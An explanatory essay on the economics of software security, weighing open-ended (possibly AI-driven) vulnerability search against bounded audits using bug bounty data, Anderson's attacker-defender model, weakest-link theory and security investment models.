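# Does software security reward endless search for the last vulnerability?

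## Software flaws, who pays for them, and what a convex reward is

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect in software that someone can use to break its security, for instance to read private data or take over the machine. Large programs contain many flaws, and the companies that make them know about only some. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day while the software's maker does not yet know about it, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Attackers look for flaws to use and defenders look for flaws to fix, and both pay for them, sometimes in large sums.

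### The life of one flaw

Suppose a chat program plays animated stickers. When a sticker scrolls off the screen, the program releases the memory that held it, but the programmer forgot that the animation timer still keeps the old address. At the next tick, the program goes back to that address and treats whatever is now there as a sticker.

This is a use-after-free error. Usually nothing happens, or the program crashes. But attackers can time memory operations so that their own data lands in the freed space, and may then be able to run their own code, as the trade news site SecurityWeek explains in a report on a similar flaw. Such errors are common. In one 2026 release of Chrome, Google's web browser, use-after-free errors and poor checking of untrusted input made up most of the flaws, according to SecurityWeek.

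The sticker defect may sit in the program for years, and nobody pays for it because nobody knows it is there. Then somebody's testing tool feeds the program a damaged sticker and the program crashes. That person now has a candidate report, a suspected flaw that nobody has confirmed, which is worth little on its own. In the early-2025 version of its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google told researchers not to send in a bare crash dump. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, complain that people in public debate use the word "bug" for everything from a suspicion to a working attack and count them all as equal. Their example is a search of the Firefox browser with an AI model, in which 112 submitted reports yielded 22 accepted vulnerabilities.

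Next, an engineer at the chat company reproduces the crash, traces it to the timer and agrees that it is a security problem. The candidate report is now a confirmed vulnerability. The company itself is an obvious buyer, and it may run a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws so that the company can fix them. The finder has to be quick, because Google pays only for the first usable report of a given flaw. The bounty also has to be open, so the finder of a real flaw can go unpaid, at least for a while. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty for its open-source software after a flood of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

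An attacker who finds a crash still needs an exploit, which is a working method of using a vulnerability to gain access or control. Many vulnerabilities never yield one. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), which draws on interviews with about thirty people in or near the trade, lists what a seller has to establish: whether anyone can do something useful with the flaw, whether the exploit works every time or sometimes fails in a way that alerts the target, and whether it works on one version of the program or several. Her interviewees estimate that the whole job takes six to eighteen months of full-time work for a widely used product. The maker may find and patch the flaw during that time, and the exploit would then lose much of its value.

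Even if the sticker exploit works, it may not get the attacker very far. Modern systems confine risky code to a sandbox, a walled-off area from which it cannot reach the rest of the machine, and a careful designer would put the code that draws stickers in one. The attacker would then need a second flaw to get out of the sandbox and perhaps a third to take over the operating system. Exploits combined to get past successive layers of defence form an exploit chain. DeSombre Bernsen reports that chains usually sell for more than single exploits and that attackers now often need one to achieve anything against a modern system. A firm that is missing one link may buy it through a middleman, so the sticker exploit has a possible buyer even though it is no use alone.

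In August 2026, researchers at the security company XBOW directed AI agents to build a chain of three flaws that led from an ordinary Chrome tab to running code outside the browser's sandbox. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) reports that the work took six days and about $40,000 in model charges, and that a team of four would once have needed six to nine months. Google paid $250,000 for the chain. The months of work that DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees described in early 2025 are already a poor guide to how long the best-equipped teams need.

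The last stage is the patch, which the maker pays its engineers to write or volunteers write in their spare time. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) describes the process for Firefox. A developer writes a fix, others review it, and it goes into the main code and then into the versions that people run. The project then releases an update and announces the flaw, usually on the same day. The process is longer for phone chips, because their makers must pass patches on to the phone manufacturers (*Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?*, 2024). Even a finished patch protects only the people who install it, so Google (2026) says in the notes to a Chrome release with 327 security fixes that it may withhold details of the flaws until most users have updated. One of those fixes, released in August, was for a use-after-free error that an outsider had reported in March.

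### How people search, and for whom

Bug bounties began in the mid-1990s with Netscape, an early browser company. Anyone may take part, and the software's maker pays for the flaws people find rather than the hours they work. The average reward is much smaller than the sums that make headlines. Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money* put it at around $250 per vulnerability in 2022, when the top offers ran into the millions.

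An exploit broker is a firm that buys working exploits and resells them, mostly to governments. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* describes the clients of Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, as institutional. Some brokers operate well outside the law. *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Brokerage* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the United States sanctioned the Russia-linked broker Operation Zero in February 2026, accusing it of trading in stolen government tools. A broker's customers want the flaw to stay unfixed, while a bounty's sponsor wants it fixed, so it is hard to sell the same discovery honestly to both.

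In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to attack its own system and report any way in they find. ETSI's *Security Testing Terminology and Concepts*, a working paper from the European telecommunications standards body, places such tests late in a product's development. The testers follow whatever route looks promising, so a good result means only that they did not get in during the time they had.

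In a code audit, reviewers read the program's source code, or an agreed part of it, looking for mistakes. They can catch an error that no test triggers, such as a missing check on who may delete an account. But they can miss the sticker timer flaw, because each of the two pieces of code involved looks fine by itself.

Fuzzing means testing a program with huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to make it fail. ETSI describes testers building thousands of misuse cases for every normal use of a program. Fuzzing works well for memory errors because they tend to crash the program. It is much less effective at finding a missing account check, because the program does the wrong thing without crashing.

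Any of these techniques can be used in a short or long search, and the length matters more than the technique for the argument over endless search. A bounded audit is a search for flaws with a fixed scope, budget and stopping rule. For example, three reviewers might spend two weeks on the sticker code and then write up what they have. The stopping rule can also depend on results, as when a team runs a fuzzer until it has gone 48 hours without a new crash. An open-ended search continues for as long as more flaws might exist. Since it is usually impossible to prove that a large program has none left, in practice the search continues for as long as people use the program.

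A company that buys the same two-week audit every spring is buying a series of bounded audits, because each year it decides again whether the next one is worth the money. An open-ended search includes no such decision. The term "open-ended search" also doesn't describe the searcher's motives. A manager could keep an open-ended search going with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any result above a set threshold, by assigning it one limited shift after another.

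### Convex and concave rewards

A reward is convex if each unit adds more than the one before, and concave if each unit adds less. The units can be anything countable, such as flaws or weeks. The table shows one reward of each kind, both totalling 16 after four units.

| Units | Convex reward: total | Added by this unit | Concave reward: total | Added by this unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
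| 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 16 | 1 |

Suppose each unit costs 4 to obtain. Under the concave reward, a sensible searcher stops after two units, because the third would bring in only 3. Under the convex reward, the first two units lose money, and the searcher only breaks even after four. If the pattern continues, a fifth unit would add 9, and each later one would add even more. Under the convex reward, the searcher should therefore either not start or continue until the units run out.

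Convexity also makes gambles attractive. A coin flip that yields either no units or four is worth 8 on average under either reward. Two units for certain are worth 4 under the convex reward and 12 under the concave one, so only a searcher with the convex reward should take the coin flip.

A concave reward still rises, and its later units may be well worth having if they take little effort or money to get. A big reward need not be convex. A flat payment of a million dollars for every flaw would be neither convex nor concave, since the tenth flaw would add as much as the first.

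### Three curves that are easy to confuse

People who say that security has convex rewards may mean any of three curves, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

One curve plots the reward against the severity of a single flaw. For Chrome, Google now pays a base of $2,000 for memory corruption, $4,000 for a controlled read in one of the browser's more privileged parts, and up to $20,000 for a controlled write, according to *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026). The first step up adds $2,000 and the next can add $16,000, which looks convex. Some of the steepness probably comes from how Google calculates the reward. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* describes the version of the scale from earlier in 2026 as a base sum with multipliers for how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and how far they can exploit it. Multipliers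 compound, so three improvements that each doubled the payment would raise it from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8.

But severity has no natural unit. Nobody can show that a controlled write is exactly one step worse than a controlled read, and putting three more steps between them would flatten the curve without changing any prices. More importantly, the curve relates price to severity for one flaw at a time. Paying $250,000 for an exploit chain is no evidence that the tenth flaw is worth more than the ninth.

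A different curve plots safety against the number of flaws closed. Suppose the chat program has four flaws left, any one of which is enough for an attacker, and the attacker has an even chance of finding each, independently of the rest. With all four open, the chance that the attacker misses every one is only 1 in 16. Each flaw the company closes doubles this chance. The curve is therefore convex, since each fix adds more safety than the one before, and closing the last flaw adds eight times as much as closing the first.

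The shape of the curve depends heavily on the setup, though. If the attacker instead needs a chain of three particular flaws and has no substitute for any of them, closing one stops the attack and closing the other two adds nothing, so the curve is concave.

The curve that matters for a budget plots safety against effort, and its shape depends on how quickly flaws become harder to find. In the earlier example, any one of the four flaws is enough. Suppose each takes three times as long to find as the one before.

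| Flaws closed | Chance that the attacker finds nothing | Gain from this flaw (points) | Weeks spent finding it | Gain per week (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 12.5% | 6.25 | 1 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 25% | 12.5 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 50% | 25 | 9 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 100% | 50 | 27 | 1.9 |

So the reward for the same search is convex in flaws closed and concave in weeks worked. Each flaw is worth twice as much as the one before but takes three times as long, so the gain per week falls. If each flaw took only 1.5 times as long as the one before, the gain per week would rise and both curves would be convex. The numbers are invented, and a real defender is worse off than the one in the table, who knows there are four flaws to find.

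### The question and three answers to it

The question is whether the rewards of security work justify an open-ended search for flaws, perhaps by AI agents running continuously, or whether bounded audits are enough. One answer is that the search should never stop, because an attacker needs only one flaw, so a single remaining flaw can undo the work of fixing the others. Another is that defenders should stop once finding and fixing the next flaw would cost more than it is worth. A third is that the search need not be endless, because a program's flaws can run out, or its designers can build it so that whole classes of flaw cannot occur.

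## The case for endless search because attackers need only one flaw

The case for endless search begins with the difference between what attackers and defenders must do. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, says in The Economist's *Computer security is broken from top to bottom* (2017) that "the attackers only have to find one weakness," while the defenders have to plug every hole.

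### Paddy and Brian

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), put numbers on this difference. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers in Belfast. Brian works for the army and has to learn of each bug before Paddy does. The computer runs a large product such as Windows 2000. Anderson supposes that it has a million bugs and that a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs, the evaluation labs and information from allied governments, which together give him the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing a year.

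Anderson writes that after a year Paddy has found one bug and Brian has found 100,000, yet there is only a 10% chance that Brian has found Paddy's. The 100,000 and the 10% are both ten times too high for Anderson's inputs. If there are a million bugs and each turns up once in a billion hours, a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours. At that rate Paddy finds one in a year, but Brian finds about 10,000 in his 10 million hours. That is 1% of the total, so there is a 1% chance that he has found Paddy's bug. Brian would need 100 million hours a year to get Anderson's results, so Anderson may have dropped a zero.

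The correction strengthens Anderson's point. Anderson expects Brian to find Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy will have nine more. But with the stated inputs, Brian needs 100 years on average to find it. After ten years, he has about a 10% chance of knowing any given one of Paddy's ten bugs, and less than a one-in-a-billion chance of knowing all ten.

Brian does so badly because Paddy can use any bug, while Brian has to find the particular one that Paddy found. Finding a particular bug takes a billion hours, while finding any bug takes a billion hours divided by the number of bugs. Paddy's advantage per hour therefore equals the number of bugs, which is a million to one. Brian puts in 10,000 times as many hours, which is far too few to make up for it. If the program had only one bug left, both would be looking for the same bug and Paddy would have no advantage.

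A lot depends on whether a million bugs is a reasonable estimate. The Economist cites an estimate by the programmer Steve McConnell that people make 10 to 50 errors in every 1,000 lines of code, and that careful checking at big companies can reduce this to about 0.5. Anderson puts Windows 2000 at 35 million lines, so a million bugs would be 29 per 1,000 lines, well within McConnell's range for unchecked code. At 0.5 per 1,000 lines, there would be 17,500 bugs. Paddy would then need 57 years on average to find one, but Brian would probably still not have found the same bug by then.

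### Anderson's three escapes

Anderson considers three ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage, the first being that most bugs may be harmless. If only 1% are critical to security, Paddy has 10,000 flaws to look for instead of a million, and he needs about 100 volunteers to find one in a year. Anderson thinks Paddy would more realistically swap information with other attackers in a grey market. The group would still put in only a hundredth of Brian's hours, and Brian would still have only a 1% chance of having found the same flaw.

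Anderson treats this as a small change, and with a million bugs it is. But if the code is well checked and has 17,500 bugs, 1% is only 175 flaws. Paddy's side would then need 5.7 million hours to find one in a year, more than half of what Brian has. A part-timer could not put in that many hours, although a government might. Anderson's conclusion that even an attacker with modest resources can break any large system therefore depends on the system having a great many usable flaws.

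The second escape is to fix many flaws at once. Anderson's example is the stack overflow, an error in which data spills out of the memory set aside for it and can overwrite the program's own records. If half the critical flaws were stack overflows, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) might remove them all, but that would only double the time Paddy needs.

The third is to make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that this would happen soon. A small, strict core makes applications harder to write, and a company selling an operating system needs to attract application developers.

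All three escapes reduce the number of flaws, and none has Brian searching for longer. Anderson concludes that attack is simply easier than defence. People who favour endless search agree, but he does not recommend their remedy. In a postscript written just after the attacks of September 11, 2001, he argues that local protection isn't enough and that deterrence and retribution may also be needed. His model is the suppression of piracy, which took many treaties and naval actions over more than a century.

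He also gives a reason to think Brian has less help than it seems. Suppose a computer scientist at an American intelligence agency discovers a new exploit for Windows 2000. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese, and its staff would get credit for successful operations. Some of the people best able to find flaws therefore have good reason not to report them, so a defender cannot safely leave the search to others.

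### The weakest link

Economists had studied a similar problem before Anderson wrote. They usually assume that the amount of a shared good, such as clean air, is the sum of everyone's contributions, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two exceptions. Under his weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under his best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

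Hirshleifer's best-known illustration is Anarchia, a low-lying island where each family builds its own stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everybody, so a family that builds any higher than that wastes the extra effort. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks objects that a family could build a second wall around its own land, much as software makers add layers of defence.

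Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to computer systems. He compares cases where reliability depends on the total effort of the people involved, on the least effort or on the greatest. In the least-effort, or weakest-link, case, the person with the least to gain from reliability, relative to how hard they find the effort, sets the level for everyone. If people differ in how hard they find it to take care, adding more of them makes such a system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very careless. When reliability depends on total effort, a larger group makes the system more reliable.

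Anderson suggests in the *Economics* chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2020) that writing code can be a weakest-link job, since the most careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability however careful the others are. Testing is closer to a sum of efforts, because one tester may find a flaw that another misses. He thinks this is why growing software companies hire more testers and fewer but better programmers. By the early 2000s, Microsoft had more test engineers than software engineers. The difference between the two jobs supports the case for endless search, because although another programmer may do harm, another searcher is nearly always of some use.

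The theory does not make every reward convex, though. On Anarchia, if nine stretches of wall are finished and the tenth is missing, the island floods as if there were no wall, so finishing the tenth provides all of the protection. The reward is therefore about as convex as possible in the number of stretches finished. But once the wall is complete, raising it all by another metre may add less safety than the previous metre did. Varian combines everyone's efforts into a single figure and assumes that the chance of success is concave in that figure. A defender who argues from convexity therefore has to count gaps closed rather than hours worked.

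Varian ends by briefly considering an attacker who is trying to make the system fail. He supposes that the outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If effort is easier for the defender than for the attacker, relative to what each stands to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. If it is easier for the attacker, the defender "has to go all out". Paddy, who can get a list of informers with 1,000 hours of spare time, looks like the second kind of attacker. So an all-out defence makes sense against some attackers but would be wasted on others.

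### What the last fix is worth

The chat program with four flaws, where each fix was worth twice as much as the one before, is an example of a general rule. If an attacker independently has probability p of finding each of n flaws, the probability that he misses them all and the system stays safe is (1 − p)^n.

Closing one flaw raises this from (1 − p)^n to (1 − p)^(n−1), a gain of p(1 − p)^(n−1). For any p between 0 and 1, the gain grows as n shrinks, so the reward is convex in the number of flaws closed. If p is 1, as with the missing stretch of wall on Anarchia, closing a flaw gains nothing until the last one, which raises the value from 0 to 1.

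The table takes a program with 20 flaws and an attacker who has a 20% chance of finding each.

| Flaws still open | Chance that the system stays safe | Gain from closing one more (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.3 |
| 15 | 3.5% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.7% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 32.8% | 8.2 |
| 2 | 64% | 16 |
| 1 | 80% | 20 |
| 0 | 100% | – |

Closing the first ten flaws raises the chance of safety from about 1% to 11%, and closing the other ten raises it to 100%. The last fix alone adds 20 percentage points, about 70 times as much as the first. If a bounded audit finds half the flaws, the attacker still gets in 89% of the time.

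This conflicts with the usual stopping rules, since teams often end a search when new flaws become rare. Flaws may be rare because few are left, and the table shows that fixing those last few is worth the most. A team that stops then has made only the less valuable fixes. It also can't tell whether it has one flaw left or none, which is the difference between 80% and 100%.

More attackers make the curve steeper. If ten attackers try independently, each with the same 20% chance per flaw, a system with one flaw left stays safe only 11% of the time, and one with two flaws left about 1% of the time. Fixing the last flaw then raises the chance of staying safe by 89 percentage points, compared with 20 for a single attempt. Ten independent yearly attempts by one attacker have the same effect. The argument is therefore strongest for software that stays in use for years and attracts many attackers,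 such as a browser or a phone's operating system.

Anderson's numbers give a much flatter curve. Paddy has a one-in-a-million chance of finding each of a million bugs in a year, so there is a 36.8% chance that he finds none. If Brian worked for a year before Paddy started, and somebody fixed the 10,000 bugs he found, this would rise to 37.2%. Fixing the last 10,000 bugs would add a full percentage point, only about 2.7 times the gain from fixing the first 10,000. The curve is flat because Paddy would find only one bug on average. The table's curve is steeper because its attacker would find four on average, so most fixes still leave him with another way in.

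The calculation also assumes that the first flaw the attacker finds does all the damage. That seems fair for Paddy, who needs to steal the list only once. But suppose each flaw exposed a different customer's records, so that the harm grew with the number he found. He would expect to find four of the 20 flaws at the start, and each fix would reduce that number by 0.2, so the last fix would be worth the same as the first.

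Many attacks need several flaws in a row. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes this as an "OR-of-ANDs" structure, in which every step on a path has to work but the attacker needs only one path. If a system has three layers with ten flaws in each, and any flaw in one layer will combine with any in the next, there are 1,000 possible exploit chains. The alliance argues that defenders therefore face combinatorial complexity, and that AI makes this worse by helping attackers search and choose targets at scale. However, the 1,000 chains are all built from the same 30 flaws, and a defender who fixed the ten in any one layer would block every chain.

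The derivation therefore assumes that the attacker is equally likely to find each flaw, that his chances of finding them are independent, and that one flaw is enough. It also leaves out the cost of finding each flaw. Later sections examine all four points.

### Stopping halfway

If the assumptions hold, an incomplete search still leaves attackers a way in. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) compare the defender to a country building a wall along its border. They argue that a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as effective as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go through any gap. Their example is France's Maginot Line, which did not extend along the Belgian border. Germany exploited that gap in its successful 1940 invasion.

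They then build a simple model of a race to find zero-days. Attacker and defender each find flaws at random, in proportion to their effort, and the attacker can use only those the defender has not found. If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average, because there is a one-in-ten chance that both found the same flaw. If each side finds five, the attacker has 2.5 on average. If each finds nine, the average is 0.9 again, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) attributes this result partly to the asymmetry Fisher described, that the attacker can use whatever the defender has missed.

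The same thing happens if better tools speed up Paddy and Brian equally. The next table uses Anderson's inputs and assumes, generously, that somebody fixes every bug as soon as Brian finds it.

| Speed-up for both sides | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Share of all bugs Brian finds | Bugs Paddy has that Brian lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
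| 500 times | 500 | 99.3% | 3 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

If tools are 100 times faster, Brian finds almost two-thirds of the bugs in Windows but is much worse off than when he found 1%. If they are 1,000 times faster, Paddy will probably have no bug he can use. Brian reaches that point only because he starts with 10,000 times Paddy's hours. Against an equally well-funded attacker, he would have to search far more thoroughly.

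This is probably the best argument for open-ended search by machines. If searching has become fast for both sides, defenders cannot go back to the slow race, and stopping partway leaves them at the worst point in the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote when people could still consistently find flaws that automated tools could not, and thought better tools might help attackers first and defenders in the long run. XBOW's agents built their exploit chain roughly 30 to 45 times faster than a human team once would have. One project is weak evidence for a general rate, but if tools sped up both Paddy and Brian that much, Paddy would have between 22 and 29 usable bugs a year instead of one.

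Even a defender who found every flaw would have to keep searching, because programmers keep adding code. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson expects new code to dominate a system's overall reliability, and suggests that each round of it may add enough bugs to cancel the gains from the last round of fixes. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave new flaws out of their simple model, but they say the defender has the long-run advantage only if flaws are found faster than programmers introduce them. For a program still in development, that means searching every new release.

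## The case for stopping when the next flaw costs more than it is worth

Searching every new release for flaws costs money that a defender could spend elsewhere. On the economic view of security, a defender has to make attacks unprofitable, which can be much cheaper than making them impossible. If exploiting a flaw costs more than it earns, the flaw can remain in a program for years without attracting a thief. A defender who takes this view keeps searching only while the next fix would prevent more harm than it costs to find and make.

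In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor disputes the saying that attackers need just one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect. Every sizeable program has flaws, so if the saying were right, no system would be secure and any effort short of perfection would be worthless. Gaynor says skilled practitioners instead ask what an attack would cost, what skills it would take and how much the target is worth.

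Those questions lead to measures that leave every flaw in place. A sandbox forces the attacker to find another flaw. Hashing scrambles stored passwords so that they are hard to recover, which makes a stolen password file less valuable. Exploit mitigations make it harder to turn a flaw into a working attack, and monitoring lets the defender catch intruders before they do much damage. Gaynor points out that monitoring reverses the saying, because a single mistake can give the attacker away.

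The defender has to estimate what the attacker can afford, which is difficult. Gaynor admits that even a careful defender can get this wrong, for instance by preparing for amateurs and then facing Russian military intelligence. Developers also tend to overestimate how hard their mitigations are to bypass, so Gaynor recommends having a team attack the system to find out. Even a good estimate goes out of date. When AI agents make exploit chains much cheaper to build, as XBOW's did, a system can become worth attacking even if nothing in it has changed.

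### Three barriers

In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, Hoepman objects to comparing a secure system to a chain. Good designers build in redundancy, as in a plane that can land after losing an engine. A burglar who breaks the weakest lock in a house still has to get past the alarm.

His best example is a smart card that holds electronic money. Suppose a thief breaks the card's protection and gives himself a higher balance. The issuer keeps its own record of what the balance should be, so it can notice the extra spending and send the card's number to shops' card readers, which then refuse the card. The money the thief has already spent is lost, but the amount is usually small.

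Layers of defense help more when they fail independently. Suppose an attacker must get through three independent barriers and has a 0.3 chance of breaching each. The chance of breaching all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or just under 3%. To do as well with a single barrier, the defender would have to cut its chance of failing by 91%. Three mediocre barriers can therefore replace a very thorough search if they are independent.

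But the barriers may share a flaw, perhaps because they all use the same code or accept the same administrator password. In the next table, each barrier still has a 30% chance of failing, but part of that chance comes from a shared flaw that opens all three.

| Chance of a shared flaw that opens all three | Chance that the attacker gets through |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 6.7% |
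| 10% | 11.0% |
| 30% | 30.0% |

A 5% chance of a shared flaw makes the attacker about two and a half times as likely to get through. Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would reduce the risk only from 6.7% to 5.5%, whereas removing the shared flaw would reduce it to 1.8%. So even a defender who relies on layers has good reason to search hard for flaws, as long as the search concentrates on what the layers share.

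Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, describes a common weakness of this kind. Many companies use one identity provider, the system that checks who is logging in, for their everyday computers and the infrastructure behind them, including backups. Mandiant calls this a single point of failure. An attacker who takes over that system can encrypt a company's files and delete the backups it needs to recover.

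The 2.7% figure is also for a single attempt. If the attacker makes ten independent attempts and has to start again from the outside each time, his chance of getting through at least once is 24%. If he gets up to ten tries at each barrier and keeps his progress, it is 92%. Monitoring can bring the chance down from 92% to 24% by throwing intruders out before they can try the next barrier.

### What an exploit is worth to a thief

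In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) try to explain why most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed, when the weakest-link theory implies that far more of them should be victims. Their explanation is that an attacker who targets millions of people at once faces a sum-of-effort defence. He has to make money across everyone he attacks, so his profit depends on the careful users as well as the careless ones.

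Their example is an attacker who uses the name of a customer's dog to get into a bank account. If learning each dog's name cost $2, and one name in a thousand opened an account with $500 in it, attacking a million people would cost $2 million and bring in $500,000. The attacker can't tell which customers are careless enough to rob this way without paying to investigate everyone else too.

A flaw in popular software is much more useful to a mass attacker than knowing that one person's password is their dog's name, because once somebody has written the exploit, it costs very little to use it on another machine. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* calls attacks scalable if their cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked. Florêncio and Herley's argument is therefore more reassuring about bad passwords than about browser flaws.

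Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, work out what such an exploit is worth. Their thief uses one unreported flaw to rob one organisation after another, until somebody notices how he gets in and the software's maker patches the flaw. Let L be the loot from each successful theft, f the chance that an attack fails, c the chance of conviction, F the cost of the punishment and d the chance that an attack exposes the flaw. The exploit is then worth

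((1 − f) × L − c × F) / d.

Suppose each victim has $20,000 to steal and half of all attacks fail. Each attack also carries a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $200,000 and a 5% chance of exposing the flaw. The thief expects to make $8,000 per attack and to use the exploit 20 times, so the exploit is worth $160,000. If victims get better at noticing and reporting attacks, and the chance of exposure rises to 10%, it is worth only $80,000. A thief who would have to spend $100,000 to find and exploit a flaw would then give up, even though the program has as many flaws as before. If that cost fell to $40,000, the attacks would be profitable again.

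Schechter and Smith warn that an organisation that considers only its own losses will underestimate its risk. With $20,000 to steal, it may feel safe from an exploit that costs $100,000, but the thief counts what he can steal from everyone who runs the program. The formula also assumes that he robs his victims one at a time. If he automates the attack and hits them all before a patch is ready, exposing the flaw no longer protects the later victims. His main worry is then that each extra victim raises his chance of losing everything.

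None of this protects a single valuable target. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker* explains that an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs the value to be visible and concentrated in a few of them. The list of informers in Anderson's example meets both conditions. Paddy wants only one computer and isn't after money, so he doesn't have to make a profit across a million machines. Schechter and Smith say their model covers thieves who avoid expected losses, not adversaries such as terrorists. A defender facing Paddy can still use layered defenses and monitoring, but can't count on him to stop when the attack becomes a bad investment.

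### Waiting for attackers to show the weak point

A defender often doesn't know which weakness attackers will use. Böhme and Moore (2010) ask whether it then makes sense to wait for attacks before adding defences. In their model, the iterated weakest link, a defender protects something valuable against a list of possible attacks. The defender knows what each defence costs, but only roughly what each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and, in each round, uses the cheapest attack still open if it is profitable. The defender can then block that attack before the next round.

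Their real-world example is British bank cards. When banks began to require a PIN in shops, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But thieves switched to cash machines abroad and to purchases that don't require presenting the card, and they did so faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks then began giving customers devices that check the PIN for online purchases.

Böhme and Moore also give a numerical example with a $1 million asset and 25 possible attacks, where a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000 and so on. The table compares a defender who can buy defences only once with one who can add more after each attack. The level of uncertainty measures how far the true attack costs differ from the defender's estimates.

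| Uncertainty | One chance: defences bought | Rounds with an attack | Return on spending | Can add later: defences bought in advance | Rounds with an attack | Return on spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | – | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | – | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

With no uncertainty, 11 defences deter every attack, even though 14 of the 25 possible attacks would still work. The cheapest of those 14 would cost the attacker $26,000, more than the $25,000 the defender stands to lose. Blocking a twelfth attack would therefore add no safety.

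With a little uncertainty, the defender who can wait buys nine defences instead of 12. He suffers more attacks but gets a better return, because he buys fewer defences against attacks that never come. At higher uncertainty, the defender with only one chance gives up, since he would have to buy too many defences to be reasonably sure of covering the weakest point. The defender who can wait still protects against the likeliest attacks and waits for actual attacks to reveal the other weak points.

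Waiting to fix weaknesses until attackers use them can cost less than fixing them all in advance, if each attack does little enough damage. Suppose a company suspects 20 weaknesses, each of which would cost $10,000 to fix, and attackers will eventually use four of them once each. Fixing all 20 in advance costs $200,000. Waiting costs four fixes plus the damage from four attacks, which comes to $140,000 if each attack does $25,000 of damage. The two plans cost the same if each attack does $40,000 of damage. At $1 million per attack, waiting costs more than $4 million.

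Waiting therefore works only if the defender notices the first attack and can survive it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the espionage cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went undetected for a median of 122 days. It also reports that attackers first used a flaw an average of seven days before its patch was released. A company that waits for an attack to reveal a weak point may learn of it months after spies have taken the information they wanted.

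Böhme and Moore find a further limit when defences need large upfront investments. In that case, defenders facing moderate uncertainty do better to protect more in advance. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own losses, and note that governments may have to step in if others bear part of the harm.

The model is also very sensitive to the cost of attacks. The returns in the table fit a price of $1,000 for the first defence and $100 more for each one after that, so 11 defences cost $16,500 a round. If better tools made every attack 10% cheaper, a defender with no uncertainty would need 13 defences, costing $20,800, and would still be completely safe. If attacks became 15% cheaper, he would need 15 defences, costing $25,500. That is more than the $25,000 he would lose to an attack, so his best choice would be to buy none. Judging by XBOW's project, attack costs have probably fallen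 by far more than 15% for some kinds of flaw.

### A limit on spending

Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), gave the best-known answer to how much a firm should spend on security. They calculate the expected loss from a breach of a set of information by multiplying the chance of the breach by the harm it would do. For two broad families of assumptions about how spending reduces that chance, they show that the firm should never spend more than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss on protecting the information.

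In one of these families, each extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. If the expected loss without any spending is E, spending z reduces it to E × e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. The firm should stop when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of loss, which happens when

k × E × e^(−kz) = 1, or z = ln(kE) / k.

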